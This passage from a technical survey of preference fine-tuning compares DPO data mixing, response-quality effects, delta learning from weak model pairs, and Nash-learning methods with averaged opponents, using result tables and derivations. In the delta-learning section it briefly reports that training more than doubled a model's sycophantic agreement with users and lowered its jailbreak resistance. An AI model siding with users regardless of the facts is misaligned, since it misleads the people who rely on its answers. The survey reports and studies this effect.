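The paper's summary gives an average improvement of 6.03% over training on one source. This figure is in percentage points and matches the results for Tülu alone. The same calculation gives 3.0 points for Llama and 4.5 for the two models together. The reported advantage of 3.05 over HyPO and DPO-Mix-P is also for Tülu, and the equivalent for Llama is 1.8.

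HyPO trains on external pairs with DPO and uses samples from the current policy to penalise KL divergence from the starting model. DPO-Mix-P draws its pairs from two blends of the current and starting policies, similar to the altered policies in PILAF. Both methods generate text throughout training, whereas SIMPLEMIX generates all its responses beforehand. DPO-Mix-P uses no external responses, so its lower score may be due more to the lack of external data than to the way it blends policies. Li and Khashabi used the same learning rate and $\tau$ for every method, and they caution that other settings might change the results.

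They varied the proportions of own and external data while keeping the total fixed, and an even split worked best for both models. A much smaller share of own data can also help. Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu model and mixed its own responses into a set of external pairs as the rejected responses. With 10% of such data, AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.5% to 39.4% and GSM8K from 80.8% to 82.2%, but TruthfulQA fell from 58.6% to 56.7%. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. When the preferred responses were of lower quality, 10% raised AlpacaEval 2 by only 1.9 points.

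Mixing might help because external responses are more varied. To test this, Li and Khashabi made Llama's own responses more diverse, either by asking for a different answer each time or by raising the sampling temperature as high as 3. None of these runs scored above 27%, compared with 29.4% for the mixture. But the reward model also rated the more varied responses lower in quality, with average scores of −9.4 to −10.8 compared with −3.4 for the mixed data, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

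Quality made a clear difference when they filtered the external pairs. They compared four ways of choosing a subset: the highest total reward, the highest likelihood under the starting policy (a measure Weighted Preference Optimization also uses), the largest reward gap and the least similar responses. Selecting by total reward worked best at every subset size except the largest, which kept half the pairs. Mixing the top 40% of external pairs with an equal number of the model's own improved the result further.

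### Better preferred responses or worse rejected ones?

Total reward combines the quality of both responses in a pair. Pan and colleagues varied the quality of each response separately, again starting from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They gathered five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with the same Skywork reward model. The last column in the table is the average score on GSM8K, TruthfulQA, MMLU (general knowledge) and IFEval (following instructions).

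| Preferred | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | Four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 68.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 69.1 |

On AlpacaEval 2, improving the preferred response from low to best quality adds 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst quality adds 2.9. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred response has the dominant effect. The gap is much smaller on the other four tests, where the same changes add about 3 and 2 points, respectively.

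Improving the preferred response also widens the reward gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate these effects. With the gap held roughly constant, improving the preferred responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.3% to 33.0% when the gap was large and from 21.3% to 28.4% when it was small. Widening the average gap while keeping the preferred responses the same raised the score by 1.4 percentage points when the gap went from 1.9 to 3.5 reward points, and by 0.8 when it went from 1.3 to 4.5.

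Even the smallest gap in these datasets is fairly large. If the reward scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, a response that leads by 1.34 points has a 79% chance of being preferred. The experiment shows that a moderate gap is nearly as good as a large one, but it doesn't cover pairs of almost equal quality.

### Fresh rejected responses

Pan and colleagues also studied a half-online version of DPO. The preferred responses come from another source and are fixed before training, while the current policy generates the rejected ones during training. The fixed response always counts as the better one, without a comparison. Pan and colleagues show that this method is close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

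Early in training the margin $h$ is small, so the factor $\sigma(-\tau h)$ in the DPO gradient is about $\tfrac12$ for every pair. The rejected part of the gradient then depends only on the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y^-)$. Because the current policy wrote these responses, that average is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

The logit formula from the squeezing example gives the same answer, because the average change for response $i$ is $\eta(\pi_i-\pi_i)=0$. Individual rejected responses still move the policy, but their effects cancel on average.

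A more accurate approximation is $\sigma(-\tau h)\approx\tfrac12-\tfrac{\tau h}{4}$. If the preferred and rejected responses are independent, the extra term adds a KL penalty and slightly changes the weights on the preferred responses. Leaving out that change in weights,

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}}\approx\frac{\tau}{2}\,\nabla\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(y^+)\big]+\frac{\tau}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big).$$

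The first term in the brackets is the supervised fine-tuning loss. The approximation gets worse as the policy moves away from the reference and the margins grow.

In the experiment, half-online DPO and supervised fine-tuning both used the best-ranked responses. Half-online DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and averaged 68.6% on the four other tests, compared with 35.8% and 68.1% for supervised fine-tuning. With a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, half-online DPO scored 19.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and supervised fine-tuning scored 18.7%.

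Ordinary offline DPO, trained on the same preferred responses and the worst-ranked rejected ones, scored 36.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and 71.2% on the other tests. Fixed bad responses therefore beat fresh ones by 2.6 points on those other tests, probably because they show the model what to avoid. Yan and colleagues' mathematics experiments gave mixed results on this point.

### Pairs from weaker models

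Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that pairs from models weaker than the one being trained can still help, although such pairs should be of little use if the quality of the preferred response sets the limit. They hypothesise that a model can learn from the difference, or delta, between two responses and become better than the preferred one, even when supervised fine-tuning on that response would make the model worse.

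One experiment illustrated this by counting the bold section headings in each answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote 5.9 on average, and supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. Using DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, while pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. Training on three headings over two made the model extrapolate far beyond the data, which is useful only if more of the preferred quality is always better.

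A second test used general quality instead of style. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Supervised fine-tuning on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2.

For the main experiment, Geng and colleagues again used Tülu-3-8B-SFT and its original preference prompts. The original dataset contained responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters, rated by GPT-4o at a cost of about $10,000. They replaced those responses with about 265,000 pairs in which a small model wrote every preferred response and a smaller one wrote every rejected response. No judge checked the pairs. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

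| Preferred author | Rejected author | Preferred author's own score | Tülu's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

Training on the best small pair works as well as training on the original data, but this pair is the least convincing example of weak data because it includes Qwen 2.5 3B. That model is slightly better on average than Tülu, the starting model, and solves 63% of MATH problems compared with Tülu's 31%. The Llama pair is a cleaner test because Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7% on GSM8K, just below Tülu's 76.0%. Training on its responses still raised Tülu's score to 81.5%. The smallest Qwen pair also raised Tülu's overall average, even though the model that wrote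 its preferred responses scored 11 points lower than Tülu.

Model size was a good substitute for a judge. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, and relabelling them with GPT-4o's judgements gave an average of 62.9. Pairs from the same two Qwen models also raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, while OLMo's original preference data gave 54.8.

Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. Tülu's score rose as the average difference between the two models' ratings increased to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Better preferred responses also helped, but improving them further added little once the model that wrote them was about as good as Tülu.

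Tülu got worse when trained to prefer Qwen 72B's responses over those of Qwen 32B or Qwen 14B. During training, both the preferred and rejected responses became less likely. Geng and colleagues suggest that this drop does more harm when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

### Why a difference between weak models can help

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression. A student classifier learns to prefer the labels of one teacher to those of a less accurate teacher. Each classifier is a vector, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the true vector $\theta^*$. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of these angles for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The average update moves the student in the direction

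$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}.$$

The part of this vector along $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better, however poor both are. The rest consists of the teachers' errors. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of the three unit vectors perpendicular to $\theta^*$. Training initially helps if

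$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\,e_c-e_r\rangle.$$

In a high-dimensional space, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so the right-hand side is close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs help when the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

However, if all three errors in this example are exactly perpendicular, stopping training at the best moment raises the student's accuracy only from 80% to 80.2%. With unlimited training, its accuracy falls to 57%, below either teacher's. The theorem shows how two weak teachers can improve a better student, but it doesn't explain gains of several points in language models. It also assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, which is less likely for language models trained on similar text.

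### Delta learning in Olmo 3

The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes preference tuning with delta learning, using pairs of responses from a large and a small Qwen 3 model. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO data included 125,000 of these pairs and another 125,000 with GPT judgements. This shows that developers found the recipe useful at scale. However, the large Qwen 3 model has 32 billion parameters, so it is hardly weak compared with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The release is therefore better evidence for labelling pairs by model size than for learning from weak responses.

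An unwanted difference between the models that wrote the two responses can also carry over to the trained model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with the user regardless of the facts, more than doubled after DPO. Training only on the delta pairs led to a higher rate than training only on the GPT-judged pairs.

Geng and colleagues saw a similar problem with safety. After training on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, Tülu's average on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered the average, to 79.1%, so the prompts may be partly responsible. But Qwen 3B, which wrote the preferred responses, is also easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B.

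### Can both findings hold?

Pan and colleagues emphasise the quality of the preferred response, while Geng and colleagues emphasise the difference in quality between the preferred and rejected responses. The starting model doesn't explain this disagreement, because both teams trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO. Their results overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Training on even the weakest preferred responses in Pan and colleagues' study doubled Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 score, and Geng and colleagues found that quality matters when the model that wrote the preferred responses is much weaker than the model being trained.

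Pan and colleagues derived a formula for the best DPO policy, $\pi\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(q^+/q^-)^{1/\tau}$, that allows for both effects. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, the source of the preferred responses 60% and the source of the rejected responses 50%, and responses differ only in correctness. The ratio of $q^+$ to $q^-$ is 1.2 for correct answers and 0.8 for wrong ones, so the model's odds of being correct rise by a factor of 1.5 at $\tau=1$ and $1.5^{10}\approx58$ at $\tau=0.1$.

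| Training | Predicted share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred author | 60% |
| DPO, preferred over rejected author, $\tau=1$ | 78% |
| DPO, preferred over rejected author, $\tau=0.1$ | 99% |
| DPO, preferred author over the model's fresh answers, $\tau=0.1$ | 61% |

When the current policy writes the rejected responses, training approaches supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so the policy can't become better than the model that wrote them. The policy can surpass that model if the rejected responses come from an even weaker one. Weak preferred responses therefore need to be paired with off-policy rejected responses. This is consistent with the test in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got worse after learning to prefer a sibling model's answers to its own.

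The 99% is far too optimistic for a real model, because training stops long before it reaches the exact solution. The authors also differ in style, length and safety, and the same exponent would amplify those differences.

The choice of benchmark explains some of the remaining disagreement. Pan and colleagues' evidence is strongest on AlpacaEval 2, one of the 11 benchmarks in Geng and colleagues' average. On the four other tests in Pan and colleagues' table, high-over-worst pairs beat best-over-high pairs by 1.3 points, even though their preferred responses are of lower quality. But in the datasets that changed only the rejected responses, a wider gap between preferred and rejected responses made almost no difference on MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K, so the choice of benchmark can't be the full explanation.

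How the teams built their pairs may matter too. Geng and colleagues used responses from the same two sources for every prompt, so the same kinds of difference recur throughout the data. Pan and colleagues ranked responses from several sources separately for each prompt, which guarantees a gap in reward but may make the differences less consistent. No experiment has varied the way pairs are built while holding quality and gap fixed.

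Neither account explains why training Tülu to prefer Qwen 72B's responses over Qwen 14B's made it worse. The preferred responses were excellent, and the rejected ones came from a model a fifth of the size. It is also unclear how good the preferred responses need to be before further improvement stops helping. Geng and colleagues put this point near the student's own level, while Pan and colleagues' scores kept rising up to the best responses available. The teams measured quality on different scales, so comparing their results would require scoring both sets of responses, and the student's own, with the same judge.

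## What is gained by sampling from an averaged model?

When preferences have no consistent ranking, a policy trained to beat its latest version can cycle through the same strategies. Several preference fine-tuning methods borrow an old remedy from game theory, which is to play against an average of past strategies.

Suppose three readers rank three responses from best to worst as C, A, B, as B, C, A, and as A, B, C. Each ranking is consistent, but two readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every response loses to another. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) uses an example like this to argue for treating preference training as a two-player game. Each player chooses a policy, and the payoff is the chance that its response wins the comparison. The goal is a *Nash equilibrium*, a policy that no other policy beats on average. Here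 the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time and wins 50% of comparisons against any opponent, while a policy that always gives A loses two thirds of its comparisons with C.

If training always switches to the best reply to the latest policy, it moves from A to C to B and back to A, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Fictitious play*, a method from 1951, instead picks the best reply to the average of all past policies. Starting from A and breaking ties in favour of the less used response, it picks A four times, B three times and C twice in the first nine rounds. After 99 rounds, the counts are 34, 33 and 32. The average approaches the equilibrium, but the latest policy still always gives a single response.

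For a language model, using that average would mean storing and sampling from 99 sets of weights. Munos and colleagues therefore look for *last-iterate convergence*, in which the latest policy approaches the equilibrium. They also add the usual KL penalty to both players' payoffs, which guarantees exactly one equilibrium.

### What can be averaged

Training uses a policy in three roles, and an average can fill any of them:

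- The sampler writes the responses whose probabilities the update changes.
- The opponent writes the responses they are compared against.
- The reference policy is the one from which the KL penalty measures distance.

In DPO and IPO, both responses in a pair come from the same sampler, and each serves as the other's opponent. Policy-gradient methods can sample the response being trained and its opponent from different models.

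### Nash-MD and Nash-EMA

Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, Nash-MD, is a form of mirror descent, which improves a policy while penalising its divergence from a chosen starting point. When the possible responses are few enough to list, one update with learning rate $\eta$ has three steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference: $\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}\propto\pi_t^{\,1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\eta\tau}$.
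2. Find each response's win rate against this mixture, $p(y\succ\pi_{\mathrm{mix}})$.
3. Set the new policy to $\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y)\,e^{\eta\,p(y\succ\pi_{\mathrm{mix}})}$.

With $\eta_t=2/(\tau(t+2))$, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ after $T$ updates. The mixing weight $\eta_t\tau$ is then $2/(t+2)$, which falls to 2% after 100 updates, so the bound holds even as the reference's share of the opponent shrinks toward zero. The bound is loose when the penalty is weak. At $\tau=0.008$, the value used in the experiments, it is still 12.5 after 10,000 updates.

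The version for language models, Nash-MD-PG, keeps the mixing weight constant. I write this weight as $\kappa$, although the papers call it $\beta$. The current policy writes a response $y$, and the mixture writes an opposing response $y'$. A preference model estimates the chance that $y$ wins, and the update moves the policy along

$$\nabla\log\pi(y)\left(p(y\succ y')-\tfrac12-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right).$$

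The update changes the probability of $y$ but takes no gradient through $y'$. In this method only the opponent is an average.

Nash-EMA-PG uses the same update with a different opponent, a model whose weights are an exponential moving average of the policy's past weights:

$$\bar\theta_t=\rho\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\rho)\,\theta_t.$$

At $\rho=0.999$, the weights in the average have a mean age of about 1,000 updates. Maintaining the average requires only one extra copy of the model, but a network with averaged weights doesn't generally behave like a mixture of the networks being averaged.

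### IPO-MD

Calandriello and colleagues combined the Nash-MD mixture with the IPO loss. Each update of their method, IPO-MD, works as follows:

1. Draw both responses from the mixture $\mu_\kappa\propto\pi^{1-\kappa}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\kappa}$.
2. Have a preference model estimate how likely each is to win.
3. Compute the IPO loss with each response as the winner, and weight the two losses by those probabilities.
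4. Update the current policy, without a gradient through the sampling.

At $\kappa=0$, this is online IPO. Calandriello and colleagues prove that its expected update equals that of *self-play*, in which the policy plays the game against its current self. At $\kappa=1$, every response comes from the reference, so the method becomes IPO on stale responses from the starting model.

IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG stop changing at the same policy, but their updates differ. Nash-MD-PG averages its gradient over responses from the current policy, while IPO-MD averages over responses from the mixture and is therefore off-policy.

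Neither method can sample from the exact mixture, because normalising it requires a sum over all possible responses. Both approximate it one token at a time. They run the current and reference models on the text so far, average their logits with weights $1-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, and sample the next token from the result.

The exact mixture and its token-by-token version can differ in how often they produce each opening. Suppose both policies start with X half the time and Y half the time. After X, one policy chooses between two endings with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other with 10% and 90%. After Y, both choose evenly. At $\kappa=0.5$ the exact mixture starts with X only 37.5% of the time, because it gives less weight to openings after which the policies disagree. The token-by-token version doesn't account for later tokens, so it starts with X half the time. Munos and colleagues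 left the effect of this difference to future work.

### Geometric and arithmetic mixing

The mixtures above are *geometric*, meaning they multiply powers of the two models' probabilities. An *arithmetic* mixture adds the weighted probabilities, which is the same as picking one of the two models at random to write the whole response. The difference matters most for responses to which the current policy now gives very little probability. In the table, the reference gives a response a probability of 0.2 and has a weight of 0.25, and the geometric values are not normalised.

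| Current policy | Arithmetic mixture | Geometric mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.004 |
| 0.000001 | 0.050 | 0.00002 |

In the middle row, 1,000 samples would contain the response about 51 times with arithmetic mixing and about four times with geometric mixing. With arithmetic mixing, its probability never falls below 5%, however unlikely it becomes under the current policy. Continuing to sample the response is useful if training lowered its probability by mistake, or if it will be a good reply to some later policy. If the response is simply bad, it uses up labels, and lowering its probability further adds to the squeezing effect described earlier. With geometric mixing, the response largely disappears from the samples.

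A geometric mixture that puts weight $\kappa$ on the reference is better understood as a more cautious version of the current policy than as an older one. Any policy with the same possible responses as the reference has the form $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{s/\tau}$ for some scores $s$ and KL weight $\tau$. The mixture is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(1-\kappa)s/\tau}$, so it is the policy the same scores would give with a KL weight of $\tau/(1-\kappa)$. This weight is 14% larger than $\tau$ at $\kappa=0.125$ and four times as large at $\kappa=0.75$. Calandriello and colleagues prove that when IPO-MD converges, its sampler is likewise the equilibrium of the game with the larger KL weight. PILAF's more conservative sampler has the same form as the mixture.

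Mixing with the starting model also does not separately preserve the versions in between. If the policy learned a response halfway through training and then dropped it, only an average over past policies could keep it in the data, as in fictitious play or the equal mixture in SE-POPO. No mixture can supply a response that none of its members generate. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show that standard iterative training for this game can have an exponential dependence on $1/\tau$, much as online DPO can, and they add explicit exploration to address this.

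### Intermediate mixtures and both extremes

Munos and colleagues tested a range of mixing weights on TL;DR summarisation. Every policy was a T5X-Large model (770 million parameters) trained for 10,000 updates with the same preference model, except the RLHF baseline, which used a reward model instead. PaLM 2 Large judged 2,000 comparisons for each pair of methods, which gives 95% intervals of at most ±2.3 points.

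| Share of reference in opponent, $\kappa$ | Win rate against RLHF | Win rate against self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 (fixed starting model) | 14.8% | 21.1% |

The best intermediate value beats both extremes, but the gain over self-play is uncertain. The win rate against RLHF drops by eight points between 0.125 and 0.25, then recovers at 0.375. Sampling error in the evaluation can't easily explain a drop that large, so training runs may differ by several points for reasons other than the value used. With the training preference model as judge and the KL penalty included, the policy at 0.125 scored 54.7% against self-play, and those at 0.25 and 0.375 were within a point of 50%. The drop at high values is much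 clearer. Munos and colleagues suggest that a policy trained only against the starting model overfits to that opponent.

The overview *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) quotes the 59.8% as the result for Nash learning against RLHF. Munos and colleagues warn that this figure doesn't prove Nash learning is better, because the two methods use different models of preference and they did not fully tune every method.

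Training against moving-average opponents produced worse final policies than self-play. The final policies from the two Nash-EMA-PG runs won 44.5% ($\rho=0.999$) and 36.2% ($\rho=0.9995$) of comparisons with self-play. When the averaged weights were used as the finished model, they won 46.4% and 48.8%. In the $\rho=0.9995$ run, the averaged model beat the final policy in 66% of comparisons, so averaging can improve the finished model even when the averaged model is a poor opponent to train against. Munos and colleagues suspect that averaged weights poorly approximate a mixture of policies.

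Calandriello and colleagues ran a more carefully tuned comparison at the same model size, again with PaLM 2 as the judge. They searched five KL weights for each new method and, where relevant, two mixing weights (0.125 and 0.25), then repeated the best setting with three random seeds. All the methods in the table train on newly generated responses. "RL" is a policy gradient on a learned reward.

| | Win rate against DPO | Against SLiC | Against Nash-MD-PG | Against RL |
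|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 60.8% | 60.8% | 62.1% | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD, $\kappa=0.125$ | 60.0% | 59.4% | 60.8% | 77.8% |

In direct comparisons, online IPO beat IPO-MD 51.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the two are tied. Both did much better than the baselines, but their advantage must come from something other than the mixture, since online IPO doesn't use one. Calandriello and colleagues report that mixing usually helped in a separate sweep with a lower learning rate. Those settings were not the best for IPO-MD, so the mixture may compensate for poor tuning without improving a well-tuned run.

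### Convergence without an average

If the aim is to stop the latest policy from cycling, averaging is not the only way. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, use a trial step to anticipate the opponent's next move:

1. Compare responses with the current policy and take a trial step, which gives a policy $\pi'$.
2. Go back to the weights from before the trial.
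3. Compare responses with $\pi'$ and take the real step.

The latest policy's divergence from the regularised equilibrium provably shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\tau$ at every update. Noise in the comparisons limits the final accuracy but doesn't change this rate. The guarantee requires $\eta$ to be at most $1/(\tau+2N+1)$ for $N$ possible responses. With 1,000 responses and $\tau=0.1$, halving the bound on the divergence takes about 14,000 updates at the largest permitted $\eta$, and a language model has far more than 1,000 possible responses.

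The three-reader example shows what the trial step does. The table gives the distance from equilibrium after 500 updates, as a multiple of a small starting distance. I calculated it from a linear approximation with a uniform reference and $\eta=1$. This value of $\eta$ is larger than the theorem allows, but it makes the effect easy to see.

| Opponent | No KL penalty | $\tau=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
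| Current policy (self-play) | 10 | 0.07 |
| Geometric mixture, 12.5% reference | 5.8 | 0.04 |
| Trial step, as in EGPO | 0.10 | 0.0006 |

Without a KL penalty, self-play spirals outwards. EGPO's trial step turns the spiral inwards, while mixing in the reference model only slows the outward movement. A small KL penalty stabilises all three methods, and the mixture then adds little. EGPO's advantage is smaller than it looks because each update needs two rounds of comparisons. After 250 updates, which use as many comparisons as 500 updates of the other methods, its distance at $\tau=0.01$ is 0.025.

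To apply this to a language model, Zhou and colleagues adapted the IPO loss so that the sampler and the opponent are separate. The sampler generates two responses and the opponent generates a third. The target for the margin depends on the difference between how well the first two do against the third. In theory the sampler is uniform over all responses, but in practice it is the current policy at a temperature of 2, limited to the ten most likely tokens at each step. The method therefore trains on responses from a flattened version of the policy, even though it doesn't need an averaged model.

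The experiment trained Gemma-2-2B for ten epochs on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Another Gemma-2-2B model served as the "true" preference in both training and evaluation. For each method, the table gives its win rate against the starting model, using the higher result from two checkpoints, and EGPO's average win rate against that method. MPO (Magnetic Preference Optimization) is another method with a last-iterate guarantee.

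| Method | Win rate against starting model | EGPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| Online IPO (self-play) | 72.8% | 57.2% |
| Nash-MD, with the adapted IPO loss | 72.9% | 54.7% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.2% | 73.9% |
| MPO | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| EGPO | 77.4% | – |

EGPO comes out ahead without averaging, though only narrowly against MPO. The two Nash-MD rows are for versions meant to implement the same algorithm, but they differ by 18 points, so the choice of loss and code can matter far more than the choice of opponent. The closest of these comparisons to a test of the mixture alone is between Nash-MD with the IPO loss and online IPO, and it shows a small gain. Nash-MD won 53% of direct comparisons, and the two did equally well against the starting model.

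It is also unclear whether these preferences contain the cycles the theory is meant to handle. Zhou and colleagues call them non-transitive because MPO beats Nash-MD directly despite a lower win rate against the starting model. But both methods beat the starting model, so the three do not form a cycle. A single score per model may not fit these results, but that is a weaker finding than non-transitivity.

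Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, go further and drop the KL penalty. They study optimistic multiplicative weights, a method that uses the latest change in win rates to predict the next one. If some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability, the latest policy eventually converges to an equilibrium at a linear rate. They also show that a response's probability can recover exponentially fast after becoming tiny. In principle, a policy can therefore return to an abandoned response without an averaged sampler to preserve it, though in real training the response must still appear in a sample before it can be compared with others.

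### Older data or a slower-moving target?

Small updates already do much of the averaging that fictitious play does explicitly. Take self-play with exact win rates and a constant learning rate, starting from the reference. Each update keeps a share $1-\eta\tau$ of the current log-probabilities, moves the rest towards the reference, and adds $\eta$ times the latest win rates. After many updates this gives

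$$\pi_T(y)\approx\frac1Z\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{p(y\succ\bar\pi)}{\tau}\Big),\qquad \bar\pi=\eta\tau\sum_{k\ge0}(1-\eta\tau)^k\,\pi_{T-1-k}.$$

The latest policy is therefore the regularised best response to an arithmetic average of its past versions, even though every comparison used the current policy. The average covers roughly the last $1/(\eta\tau)$ updates, or 100 at $\eta=1$ and $\tau=0.01$. These equations describe a network only approximately, but they suggest why explicit averaging adds little to a self-play run that already has an effective KL penalty.

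Recent work has mostly used moving averages for the reference policy instead of the sampler. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) used GRPO with a KL penalty towards a moving average of the policy's weights. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9%, compared with 50.8% for ordinary GRPO. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, a 3-billion-parameter model with a search engine improved from 29.7% to 45.8%. Both comparisons also include a new way of estimating the KL penalty, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the moving average.

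A penalty towards a moving average of the policy limits how fast the policy changes more than how far. In Zhang and Ba's linearised model, a constant gradient keeps pushing the policy forward while the average follows behind. The penalty slows the policy but never stops it, whereas a penalty towards a fixed model would. Too strong a pull towards the average can also cause the oscillation that averaging is supposed to prevent. With a decay of 0.99, the gap between the policy and its average starts to oscillate when the product of the learning rate, the penalty weight and the policy's greatest sensitivity to its weights exceeds 0.99, and becomes unstable when that product exceeds 1.99.

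Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, found similar benefits in small games such as Kuhn poker, where they could calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent would win against a policy. They trained policies by self-play, with a penalty for diverging from either a uniform policy or a moving average of past weights. Policies trained with the moving average were harder to exploit in most games, especially those with many useless moves. The averaged policy was often harder to exploit than the latest one. But a pretrained language model is a much better reference than a uniform policy because it already avoids most useless responses, so the gain from using a moving average may not carry over to language models.

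In both of these studies the current policy still generates the training data, so they are evidence for a slower-moving target but not for using older responses. The summarisation results are consistent with this. Moving the opponent towards the starting model improved results slightly at best, and made them much worse beyond a weight of about one half. Opponents made from averaged past weights gave worse results than plain self-play.

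There is little evidence from larger models. In the 8-billion-parameter *SIMPLEMIX* runs, training on samples from a blend of the current and starting policies (DPO-Mix-P) beat training on a fixed set of the model's own responses, but the improvement may come from the fresh data rather than the blend.

None of these experiments tests this directly. A direct test would require training the same policy with the same loss and labeller in three ways: on stored responses from earlier checkpoints, on new responses from an average of those checkpoints, and on current responses with an averaged reference.
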